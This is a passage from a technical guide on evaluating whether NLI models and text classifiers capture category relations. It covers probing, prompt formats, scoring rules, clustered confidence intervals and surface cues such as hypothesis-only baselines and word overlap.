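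*BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026), the most recent broad comparison, gives more support for a link between NLI and classification performance. It tested 38 models on 22 datasets of topics, sentiment, intents and emotions. Among the NLI models, classification performance rose almost linearly with NLI performance. This is compatible with Ma and colleagues' five runs. A larger encoder or better training data probably improves both skills, while random variation between training runs can change classification performance without changing the NLI score.

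However, NLI models are no longer the best zero-shot classifiers. In Aarab's tests, the best NLI model had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) of 0.60, and a prompted language model with 12 billion parameters reached 0.67. A reranker, a model that search engines use to score how relevant a document is to a query, scored highest at 0.72. That reranker has 8 billion parameters, while a typical NLI model has about 300 million. A reranker from the same family with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.61. Aarab did not test models above 12 billion parameters, so the comparison excludes the largest language models of late 2026.

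Aarab's plain BERT scored 0.30, and the same BERT with NLI training scored 0.53, apparently the reverse of what Ma and colleagues found. However, the method of getting an answer from the model can matter as much as the training. Aarab measured the similarity between BERT's embeddings of the text and the label, whereas Ma and colleagues used its prediction of whether one sentence follows another.

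None of the 22 datasets involves classifying entities, so the closest evidence is still the very low score of LITE's NLI model before it was trained on entity types. If an NLI model gets the pair "chemist" and "person" wrong, the same model that classifies the texts has made the error. It may still classify them well, since the words in a text often indicate its topic.

### Comparing separate answers

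Some testers can't change the classifier or replace it. They can still enter the statements one at a time and check whether the outputs fit together. Ribeiro and colleagues' method, called CheckList, includes two kinds of test for this:

- In an invariance test, the tester changes the input in a way that should leave the answer alone.
- In a directional test, the tester makes a change that should move the answer a known way.

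Both tests need only an expected relation between the outputs, not a correct label for the inputs. In an invariance test of a classifier of names, changing "Marie Curie is a chemist" to "Marie Curie is a physicist" should leave the label "person" unchanged. In a directional test, changing the original sentence to "Marie Curie is a charity" should lower the probability of "person". A classifier that uses only the name would pass the invariance test and fail the directional one. Invariance tests are not enough by themselves, because even a classifier that labels everything "person" would pass them.

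If a classifier gives each label its own independent probability, a taxonomy also implies some inequalities. For a text x and categories A and B:

- if every A is a B, then P(A | x) ≤ P(B | x)
- if nothing is both A and B, then P(A | x) + P(B | x) ≤ 1

Partly overlapping categories, such as chemist and parent, don't limit the label probabilities beyond the ordinary rules of probability, so this check can't test for "neutral". It also doesn't work for the many classifiers whose label probabilities must add up to one. Any two of those probabilities sum to at most one whatever the classifier has learned, and "chemist" can only gain probability at the expense of "person". The tester has to find out whether the probabilities must add up to one before interpreting a pass or a failure.

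Ribeiro and colleagues found many failures in models from around 2019. They changed place names in tweets about airlines, which shouldn't affect whether a tweet is positive or negative, and counted a failure if the label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. Failure rates for five models ranged from 6.4% to 20.8% when place names were changed, and from 2.4% to 15.1% when people's names were changed. On a task of spotting duplicate questions, swapping the order of the two questions changed BERT's answer 4.4% of the time.

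Their closest test of entity categories used templates to generate short passages and questions for a BERT model. One passage read "Jonathan bought a truck. Isabella bought a hamster", and the question was who bought an animal. The model failed 26.2% of such items. It failed 49.4% of items that required it to tell a job from a nationality, such as naming the job of an Indian accountant. Its F1 on its benchmark was 93.2. The tester needed correct answers for these items, but the classifier did not need an output for entailment.

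The main advantage of entering the statements separately is that it tests the original classifier with nothing trained on top, but the classifier never sees the two statements together. If it labels the name "person" in both "Marie Curie is a chemist" and "Marie Curie is a person", it may only have recognised the name each time. Using an invented name, as Wang and Song did, mostly rules out that explanation. Failures are also ambiguous, because a classifier trained on news has seen few four-word definitions and might handle the same distinction correctly in a full article.

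### Training a new layer on a frozen encoder

Most text classifiers consist of an encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector, and a small final layer, which turns the vector into a label. A tester who has the model's weights can replace the final layer with a new one trained to output entailment, contradiction or neutral, while the encoder stays frozen (unchanged by training). The new layer is a kind of activation probe applied to pairs. It usually receives the vectors u and v for the two statements, often along with their difference and their element-by-element product.

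The new layer learns from examples of the same relation that the tester hopes to find in the encoder, which is a problem because six categories make only 30 ordered pairs. A layer that can recognise the category words could memorise the right label for each pair and then do perfectly on new names, even if nothing in the encoder relates chemists to people. To prevent this, the tester should leave some category pairs, as well as some names, out of the training data.

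Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, described the general problem. If an encoder keeps all the information in its input, a powerful enough layer with enough training data can learn any task on top of it. Their remedy is to train the same layer on a control task, which has the same inputs but random labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Only memorising the words can produce a good score. They then calculated:

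selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear layer, which only multiplies and adds, scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A layer with one hidden stage scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the more powerful layer could have reached its score almost entirely by memorising. Cutting its hidden stage from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a common way to discourage memorising, did not reliably raise selectivity.

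For statement pairs, the tester could give each of the 30 category pairs a random label and use that label for every name. If a layer trained on these labels does nearly as well on new names as one trained on the true labels, the original score is weak evidence about the encoder. This control is useful only when the same category pairs appear in training and testing, because nothing can predict a random label for a new pair.

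A more powerful layer is sometimes a better choice than a simple one. In *Probing Linguistic Information For Logical Inference In Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen and Gao (2022) froze several encoders and tested for a relation close to subsumption. Given the premise "The man is holding a saxophone" and the hypothesis "The man is holding an instrument", a new layer had to decide which words correspond, such as "saxophone" and "instrument" but not "man" and "instrument". On BERT's vectors, a linear layer was right 57.4% of the time and a layer with a hidden stage 89.0%. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on random ones, was 7.3 for the linear layer and 38.8 for the other. The more powerful layer therefore scored only about 50% on random labels, the same as guessing.

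The likely reason is that a linear layer adds up evidence from each word separately and can't compare the words unless the encoder has already compared them. A tester who used only the linear layer might have concluded that BERT lacks the relation. But the 89.0% doesn't show that BERT encodes the fact that a saxophone is an instrument. In this example, the two words fill the same position in otherwise identical sentences, so a layer could match them by position.

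Control tasks also have limits. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this would make it the least selective probe in the study, but a separate experiment had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels, since the encoder's information about each word may make them easier to learn. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, low selectivity leaves open whether the probe exploited irrelevant features and does not show that the property is absent.

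Even a selective layer, like any activation probe, can't show that the classifier uses the information the layer detects. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained NLI models on pairs in which every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then froze the encoders and trained a small classifier to tell past from present. For one encoder, the small classifier was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the encoder was trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Much of the information about tense came from word vectors trained beforehand on other text. With random initial word vectors, both figures fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

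They also built an artificial task in which one string of letters "entails" another if both begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The inserted letter didn't affect the answer, but a probe could still detect it from the encoder's vectors with accuracy well above chance. These encoders were older and simpler than BERT, but there's little reason to think larger ones would discard more.

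A news classifier built on a pretrained encoder could therefore encode the fact that chemists are people without using it to choose a label. Ribeiro and colleagues made a similar observation about names. Other researchers had trained a layer on BERT that labelled names with 96.7% accuracy, but BERT models trained to classify sentiment or detect duplicate questions still changed their answers when names changed. Training the same new layer on the original pretrained encoder provides a useful comparison. If the scores match, training on news added nothing that the layer can detect.

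Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. If several suitable layers all fail even with plenty of examples, the relation is probably not in the vectors in an easily usable form, and the classifier's own final layer is unlikely to be using it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, still subtract control scores when they track concepts such as named-entity type through a language model's training. To check whether a model uses such information, they point to an earlier method that removes a probe's direction from the model's activations and measures how much the model's performance changes.

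### Asking a general model directly

The easiest method is to put both statements in a prompt and ask a language model or typed decision model whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. This tests only the model being prompted. If a company sorts its documents with a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a correct answer from GPT-6 Luna is no evidence of what the DeBERTa has learned. The method is informative about a classifier only when the prompted model also sorts the documents, and even then it receives a different question in each task.

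*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes three ways to get an answer:

- A model with a typed decision head places a marker in the input for each option, calculates a score at each marker and turns the scores into probabilities.
- An ordinary language model can score each option as a continuation of the prompt, without writing anything.
- A language model can write a reply, which a program then matches to an option. This gives a decision but no probabilities.

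When an ordinary language model scores an option oᵢ that consists of nᵢ tokens (words or pieces of words), the score is

sᵢ = (1 / nᵢ) Σₖ log P(token k | prompt and earlier tokens of oᵢ)

Dividing by nᵢ keeps a long option name from losing merely because it has more tokens. These methods can give different answers for the same model. Tang and Zheng cite earlier work in which the option with the highest first-token probability was not always the one the model chose in its written reply.

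The tester also has to choose between one question with three options and three separate yes/no questions. *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared these formats on 13 systems. In one set of tasks, the text listed how many tokens of each colour were in a bag, so the exact probability of drawing each colour was known. GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were off by 0.001 on average with yes/no questions, but by 0.161 when it had to divide the probability among the colours in a single question. Other systems did better with the single question. GPT-6 Luna's results on the single question alone would have suggested that it couldn't work out simple proportions, but its yes/no answers show that it could.

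Three yes/no answers about a statement pair needn't add up to one. Suppose a model gives 0.7 for entailment, 0.1 for contradiction and 0.5 for neutral. Dividing each by their sum, 1.3, gives about 0.54, 0.08 and 0.38. Zhou and colleagues found that answers corrected this way were better than multiple-choice answers for 10 of the 13 systems in the bag tasks. But the correction made five systems worse on 800 MultiNLI pairs, where the target was the spread of 100 people's judgements for each pair. A tester who wants to use it should first check it on labelled statement pairs rather than on an easier task.

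The better format can also change between model versions or between runs. Jev's average error on multiple-choice questions about the bags fell from 0.210 in version 1.13 to 0.037 in version 1.14, while its yes/no answers hardly changed. A system called d1-ultra did better with yes/no questions at first. About 11 days later, Zhou and colleagues ran the same items twice more under the same model name. They found no clear difference in one run and an advantage for multiple choice in the other. When a hosted model fails a statement pair, testers should repeat the pair in both formats and on more than one day before treating the failure as a gap in what the model has learned.

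## How are the answers scored, and how certain is the score?

The share of statement pairs a model gets right depends heavily on the mix of labels. The six categories used earlier (chemist, person, parent, charity, organisation and planet) make 30 ordered pairs. If "parent" means a human parent, three of these are entailments, five are neutral and 22 are contradictions. Ten names per category give 30 entailment, 50 neutral and 220 contradiction statement pairs. A model that always answers "contradiction" gets 220 of 300 right, or 73%, without having learned anything about the categories.

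### Accuracy by label

To see this, the tester can score each label separately. For a label L:

accuracy on L = (pairs with expected label L that the model answers correctly) / (pairs with expected label L)

The model that always answers "contradiction" scores 100% on contradiction and 0% on the other two labels. The average of the three is 33%, the same as for guessing.

Accuracy by label does not show which wrong answer the model gave, but a table of expected labels against the model's answers does. If the premise is that someone is a person and the hypothesis is that she is a chemist, the answer "entailment" suggests that the model does not account for the direction of the relation, while "contradiction" suggests some other problem. The score also does not show how few category pairs it depends on. All 30 entailment pairs in the example come from three category pairs, so a model that fails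 only on charity and organisation gets 67% of them right.

The tester also has to decide what to do with replies that match none of the labels. Counting them as wrong mixes formatting failures with mistakes about categories, and leaving them out can inflate the model's score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that differences between four prompt wordings accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off. Including that wording and counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. It's safer to report the number of unusable replies separately.

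### Accuracy on matched pairs

A tester can also match two statement pairs that share a hypothesis but have opposite labels. "Marie Curie is a person" follows from "Marie Curie is a chemist" and contradicts "Marie Curie is a charity". The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. For N such matches, let eᵢ be 1 if the model answers the entailment member of match i correctly and 0 if it does not, and let cᵢ be the same for the contradiction member. Then:

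pair accuracy P = (1/N) Σ eᵢcᵢ

With two possible answers, a model that guesses gets one member of a pair right 50% of the time and both right 25% of the time. With three possible answers, the figures are 33% and 11%. A model that always gives the same answer or uses only the name scores zero.

If E and C are the accuracies on the entailment and contradiction members, and the model has only these two answers to choose from, the matches divide into four outcomes:

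- both right: P
- "entailment" both times: E − P
- "contradiction" both times: C − P
- both wrong: 1 − E − C + P

*WorldFact-Bench* (2026) uses the same breakdown for programs that try to tell original images from edited ones. One of them, AIDE, called both images real in 84.19% of matches and got both right in 2.61%. Its accuracy was therefore 86.8% on original images and 2.6% on edited ones. AIDE answered "real" nearly every time, though its average accuracy of about 45% resembles that of random guessing.

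A pair accuracy well below 25% on a two-way task can be a sign that a model is giving the same answer to both versions of a question. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) gave language models pairs of dialogues that differed only in a final cue, which determined which of two values was current. The largest Llama model they tested chose correctly in both versions for 72.1% of pairs, compared with 2.7% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The Qwen model probably kept choosing the same value whatever the cue.

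Some researchers match differently worded items that have the same correct answer. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) described who stood in front of whom in a line of people, using two equivalent wordings, then asked about the two people at the ends. With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original versions correctly, but got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. If its errors on the two versions had been unrelated, it would have got both right in about 53% of pairs, so success on one version was only weakly related to success on the other. The newer GPT-5.4, using high reasoning effort, gave the same answer to both versions 99.4% of the time on lines of up to 1,024 people.

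Matches of this kind are useful for studying wording, but like invariance tests, they don't rule out a model that always gives the same answer.

Pair accuracy treats one error the same as two, and it can vary widely with how the tester handles ties, where both members of a pair get the same verdict. *Euston* (2026) reports on a model trained to tell sound mathematical statements from corrupted ones. The model gave different verdicts on the two members in 41% of 200 pairs, and was right in 84.1% of those. Giving half a point for each tie produces a score of 64.0%, while requiring both verdicts to be right produces about 34%. All three percentages come from the same answers, so a pair score means little unless the tester states the scoring rule.

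### The margin between entailment and contradiction

Both kinds of accuracy ignore how strongly the model favoured its answer. If the model returns probabilities, the tester can also compute a margin:

m = p(entailment) − p(contradiction)

*FENICE* (2024), a method for checking summaries against their source documents, scores claims this way. The margin runs from −1 to 1 and can pick up changes too small to alter the answer. These three constructed outputs show what it adds and what it loses:

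| Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Top answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | neutral | 0.20 |
| 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | neutral | 0.00 |
| 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 | tie | 0.00 |

In the top row, the answer is "neutral", but the margin shows a leaning towards entailment. The other two rows have the same margin, although one model gives nearly all the probability to neutral and the other splits it between entailment and contradiction.

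*No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) raises a similar objection to collecting human judgements on a single scale with neutral in the middle. People's ratings of neutral pairs covered the whole scale from 0 to 1, and some annotators seem to have chosen 0 for both neutral and contradictory pairs. The margin is reasonable for separating entailments from contradictions, but scoring neutral pairs also requires the neutral probability. Margins from different models are hard to compare because a higher temperature shrinks them without changing any answer.

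### Forced choice and separate readings

In a forced choice, the tester records only the option with the highest probability. A model that gives "entailment" 0.48 and "contradiction" 0.47 gets the same score as one that gives "entailment" 0.99. This matters most for categories with disputed boundaries, such as "planet".

*Could a tiny model have predicted Pluto's demotion?* (May 2026), a self-published toy study, tried to detect such a conflict. The experimenter trained very small language models on text about an invented world of objects, each with a mass, a diameter and an orbit. Each of the original 28 objects was a planet, asteroid, comet or moon. A planet called P10 stood in for Pluto, and its small mass and distant orbit put it at the edge of its category. The experimenter then added six objects labelled "dwarf" and varied how many had features like P10's. The remaining dwarfs had features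 unlike those of any other category.

The study used two training schedules. In the "curriculum" schedule, a model trained on the original objects first and then on the dwarfs alone. In the "mixed" schedule, it trained on all 34 objects together. The two schedules, two model sizes, four arrangements of the dwarfs and ten random starting points made 160 training runs. The smaller model had about 50,000 parameters. The larger one had 200,000 according to the study's text but 306,688 according to its table.

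After training, each model received P10's features followed by "P10 is a", and the experimenter recorded the probabilities it gave "planet" and "dwarf" as the next word. A label counted as held if its probability was at least 0.10. A model with 0.45 for "planet" and 0.50 for "dwarf" held both labels, while one with 0.01 and 0.99 had switched to "dwarf". Forcing each model to choose one label would have produced "dwarf" in both cases.

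Models rarely held both labels, and this was not the most common outcome under any condition. The training schedule largely decided which label won:

- On the mixed schedule, models of both sizes gave "planet" a probability close to 1 wherever the dwarfs were.
- On the curriculum schedule, the larger model gave "dwarf" about 0.9 as long as some of the dwarfs resembled P10.
- On the curriculum schedule, the smaller model varied widely between runs, with an average of 0.25 to 0.4 for "planet".

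When none of the dwarfs resembled P10, the larger model's average for "planet" on the curriculum schedule was about 0.42. The runs were split, and such an average can come from some runs near 0 and others near 1, even though it looks like a conflict between labels. A tester should therefore check each run for both labels before averaging.

The experimenter also fitted four simple classifiers to the features and labels of the 34 objects to see what the data alone implied about P10. These classifiers gave "dwarf" a probability near 1 when all six dwarfs resembled P10 and near 0 when none did. They did not assign both labels to P10 under any arrangement. Conflict may therefore have been rare because the data seldom supported two labels, not because the language models could not assign both.

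The comparison also shows that models on the mixed schedule gave answers that contradicted the features when the dwarfs resembled P10. The text had labelled the name P10 "planet" throughout hundreds of training passes, so the models may have memorized the label for that name. Giving P10's features to an object with an unfamiliar name would have tested this.

Even these separate readings were not fully independent, because both came from a single set of next-word probabilities that add up to one. Asking separate yes/no questions about entailment and contradiction for a statement pair avoids this limit. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) similarly has models judge a false claim and its logical complement separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, which a forced choice between them would not reveal.

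### Intervals when answers go together

How uncertain a score is depends on what the tester wants to conclude from it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a classifier always gives the same output for the same input and gets 160 of 200 pairs right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, but its accuracy on other names or wordings is uncertain.

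Suppose that a tester puts 20 entities into 10 templates for one category pair, and the model gets 80% of the resulting 200 statement pairs right. For n independent answers with a share s correct, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error and the 95% interval as:

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

95% interval = s ± 1.96 × SE

Here the standard error is 0.028, so the interval is 80% plus or minus 5.5 percentage points.

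But the 200 answers are not independent. A model that takes "Marie Curie" to mean the charity in one template will probably do so in the other nine as well. Statisticians call the answers about one entity a cluster. They measure how alike the answers are by the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. With m answers per cluster:

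design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample = n / design effect

The formula for the design effect comes from survey sampling, and *GYROval* (2026) applies it to language-model evaluation. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 200 answers then carry about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval widens to about ±13 points, or 67% to 93%.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% interval |
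|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 200 | ±5.5 points |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 105 | ±7.6 points |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 36 | ±13.0 points |
| 1 | 10.0 | 20 | ±17.5 points |

The value of 0.5 for ρ is an assumption, but Miller's results for MGSM, a test with 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, provide a rough comparison. Allowing for clusters made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which by the formula above implies a ρ of about 0.28. In the example, that would give an interval of ±10.4 points. Ten templates in one language are probably more alike than ten translations, so ρ could well be higher in a category test.

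With real answers, the tester doesn't have to guess ρ. Let s_ic be 1 if answer i about entity c is correct and 0 if it is not, and let s̄ be the overall share correct. Miller's clustered standard error is:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄))

The sum is large when answers about the same entity tend to be right or wrong together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the simple one.

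Adding templates for the same entities does little to narrow this interval. With ρ still at 0.5, 100 templates for the same 20 entities would give 2,000 statement pairs but an effective sample of only 40. Ten templates for 200 entities would also give 2,000 pairs, but with an effective sample of 364. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a test set of 17,942 rows was built from nine sentences. Its remedy is to resample whole sentences when computing an interval, and to give no result when there are too few sentences.

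Twenty entities are also too few for the clustered formula to be reliable. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters, below which the formula tends to understate the uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) confirmed the problem in simulations. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the 1.96 in the interval.) Of the methods tested on small clustered samples, only a Bayesian model produced intervals of the right width. It gives each cluster its own probability of success and estimates the overall rate together with the spread between clusters.

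Both of Miller's formulas also give a zero-width interval when every answer is right, which could easily happen with category pairs as simple as chemist and person. For independent answers, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which doesn't have this flaw. If the model got all 200 pairs right and the tester cautiously counted each entity as one observation, the Wilson interval would run from 84% to 100%.

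### Generalising over wording

The intervals so far apply to new entities in the same ten templates, not to new templates. A confusing template can lower the score for every entity, and adding more entities doesn't correct for this. To generalise over wording, the tester needs to sample templates as well as entities.

If every entity appears in every template, the design is crossed, and the tester can estimate how much of the variance comes from each. For one model with fixed settings, N entities and V templates, Messing's formula simplifies to:

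Var(score) = σ²_entity / N + σ²_template / V + σ²_rest / (N × V)

σ²_rest covers everything else, including cases where the classifier does badly on a particular entity in a particular template. Increasing N does not change σ²_template / V.

In the example, a single answer has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Suppose that entities account for half of this, as before, templates for a tenth, and everything else for the remaining 40%. The intervals for new entities in new templates would then be:

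| Entities | Templates | Statement pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | ±15.1 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | ±12.7 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | ±8.8 points |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | ±7.9 points |
| unlimited | 10 | unlimited | ±7.8 points |

With ten templates, the interval cannot be narrower than ±7.8 points. Doubling the number of templates and halving the number of entities gives an interval almost that narrow with only 2,000 pairs.

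The tenth assigned to templates is invented, and the real share varies a lot between tasks. Wording sometimes seems to matter little, as with the 2.7% on MMLU. But when Messing used language models to judge which of two chatbot replies was better, intervals based on one judge and one wording became less reliable as the data grew. With 2,000 comparisons, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time. The extra data had narrowed the intervals around the average for that judge and wording, which differed from the average across all judges and wordings.

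A handful of templates is also too few to estimate σ²_template well. In a simulation in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), ratings from four wordings gave an estimated variance between wordings of 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends using six to ten paraphrases and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent. For example, "[entity] works as a [category]" isn't a paraphrase of "[entity] is a [category]", because a retired chemist may still be a chemist, and "works as" doesn't apply to entities such as planets.

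Repeating the same prompt improves reliability less than using new wordings. In Kishore's simulation, the reliability of a score from one model and one wording was 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Running the same prompt five times raised it to 0.78, while using four wordings once each raised it to 0.84. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports a larger difference for activation probes. Their reliability would have reached only 0.021 with unlimited test items, compared with 0.541 with unlimited variation in the text around those items.

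A test built on three entailed category pairs can support conclusions only about those three, however many names and templates it uses. A conclusion about subsumption in general requires many more pairs, and the tester should then treat each pair as a cluster too.

### Comparing two classifiers

Testers often want to know whether one classifier did better than another, or whether further training helped. If both classifiers answered the same statement pairs, Miller advises computing the difference on each pair and then averaging. Names that are hard for one classifier are usually hard for the other, and much of that shared difficulty cancels out. If r is the correlation between the two classifiers' scores, the standard error of the difference is:

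SE_difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Suppose each classifier's score has an interval of ±13 points. Treating the scores as uncorrelated would give their difference an interval of about ±18 points, while a correlation of 0.5 would give ±13. A 10-point gap between two classifiers on a test with 20 entities could therefore be due to the choice of names.

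## Can a classifier pass on surface cues alone?

A classifier can pass a category test on wording alone if the wording predicts the label. Suppose a test about the solar system has 100 contradictions, all containing "not", and 100 entailments without it. A rule that labels every statement containing "not" a contradiction and the rest entailments scores 100% without using any information about planets.

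The tester can then add 100 entailments that do contain "not", such as "Mars is a planet" followed by "Mars is not a comet". The rule gets all of these wrong, so its accuracy on hypotheses with "not" falls to 50%. Across the whole test it still scores 67%, because the easy entailments remain. Adding 100 contradictions without "not" brings that down to 50% too. With "Mars is a planet" as the premise, the four kinds of pair look like this:

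| Hypothesis | Expected label | The rule's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mars is not a planet | contradiction | contradiction |
| Mars is a celestial body | entailment | entailment |
| Mars is not a comet | entailment | contradiction |
| Mars is a comet | contradiction | entailment |

A model can still pass the balanced test without using the premise. Both entailed hypotheses are true of the real Mars and both contradictory ones are false, so a model that has stored the facts about Mars can get all four right.

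### Guessing the label from the hypothesis

Testers look for cues in the wording with a hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier trained on the hypotheses alone, and see how often it predicts the right label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used a simple program that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 54% and 52%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

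The researchers called such cues annotation artifacts and traced them to the habits of the crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses. Contradictions often contained "nobody", "no" or "never". Neutral hypotheses added a cause or a detail, with words such as "because" and "sad". Entailed hypotheses used general words such as "animal" and "instrument", because workers had replaced "dog" or "guitar" with something broader. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of what is entailed by a sentence about two dogs running through a field.

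The "animal" cue is the most important one for category tests, because a test author also creates an entailment by replacing a narrow category with a broader one. In the six-category test used earlier, every entailed hypothesis ends in "person" or "organisation", and every neutral one ends in "chemist", "parent" or "charity". A rule that chooses the label from these words, and answers "contradiction" for "planet", gets all the entailment and neutral pairs right, along with 5 of the 22 contradictory pairs. Its average accuracy across the three labels is 74%, compared with 33% for guessing.

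An ordinary hypothesis-only baseline would miss this cue. Contradiction is the most common label for each of the six hypothesis categories, so a baseline trained for overall accuracy would always answer "contradiction". Its score would be 73%, the same as guessing the most common label every time, so the test would look free of cues. The tester should give the three labels equal weight before training the baseline.

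Automatic construction doesn't prevent the problem either. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the baseline on ten datasets, and it beat always guessing the most common label on six. On one of the six, which White and colleagues had made from property ratings, the baseline scored 86.6%, while the best published model that used both sentences had scored 80.6%.

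The most direct evidence about entity categories comes from the named-entity pairs that Poliak and colleagues made for the Diverse NLI Collection. A model that received the news sentence and the hypothesis was right 92.5% of the time, and one that received only the hypothesis was right 91.5% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. The models had probably memorised the labels of names like "Hong Kong". When the researchers trained the same two models on MultiNLI instead, which gave them no chance to memorise these labels, both scored about 53%.

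In the same collection, the pairs made from reviews have no such cue. Each review produces two hypotheses, "[name] liked the product" and "[name] did not like the product", and which one follows depends on whether the review is positive or negative. The hypothesis-only model scored 50%. A model with access to the review also scored 50% when trained on these 6,000 pairs alone, but reached 81% after training on the rest of the collection first. The comparable hypothesis-only model scored 47%.

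### Hand-written templates

Templates written entirely by hand can still contain surface cues. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies whether the probabilities language models give to sequences of sentences reflect entailment. Some of its test pairs come from templates. For example, "All of the crops failed" entails "Some of the crops failed" but not "None of the crops failed", and "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia" but not "I saw James and Olivia". In these templates, "some" and "or" mark an entailment, while "none" and "and" mark its absence.

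Merrill and colleagues pointed out this fault themselves. They had trained a small classifier on four probabilities per pair and no text, and found that it still relied on such patterns. The differences in wording were apparently large enough to affect the probabilities.

Pairs written by a language model also contain surface cues. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) examined three NLI datasets written by language models and found that a capitalised "There" was a strong sign of entailment, which it was not in SNLI. Classifiers trained on hypotheses from one of these datasets did much better on the other generated datasets than on SNLI, so different language models seem to produce some of the same cues.

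### Overlap between the two statements

A hypothesis-only baseline can't detect cues that depend on both statements, such as how many words they share. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that NLI models answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 pairs support this rule and only 261 contradict it.

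Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 template-made pairs. The rule gives the right answer for half of them, as when "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer". It fails for the other half, as when "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". HANS also covers two narrower versions of the rule, one for hypotheses that copy an unbroken string of words from the premise and one for those that copy a complete clause. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any combination, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis for being implausible.

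BERT and three older models, all trained on MultiNLI, got nearly all the pairs right where the rule works. Where it fails, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would score 50%. BERT got every pair wrong when the subject and object had changed places. Adding similar examples to the training data reduced the failures, so the original training data was probably at least part of the cause.

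Bare category pairs largely avoid the word-overlap cue. "Marie Curie is a chemist" shares the same words with "Marie Curie is a person" as with "Marie Curie is a planet", so a model that relies on overlap will give both pairs the same label and get one wrong. Overlap becomes a cue again when one category name contains another. "Ana is a film director" entails "Ana is a director", and a model could get this right merely because the hypothesis drops a word. "Ana is a former director" has the same overlap with "Ana is a director" but doesn't entail it, so a test with compound names needs both kinds of pairs.

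### Recalling that the hypothesis is true

With real entities, a model can also recall that the hypothesis is true and answer "entailment" whatever the premise says. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this on the large language models LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. They used pairs such as the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas", and separately asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown.

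They then replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one, giving "George Bush resided in Texas". The hypothesis no longer follows, but it is still true. The models answered "entailment" 1.9 to 2.2 times as often when they had judged the hypothesis true. In a manual check, 9.6% of the random premises happened to entail the hypothesis, so a few of these answers were correct.

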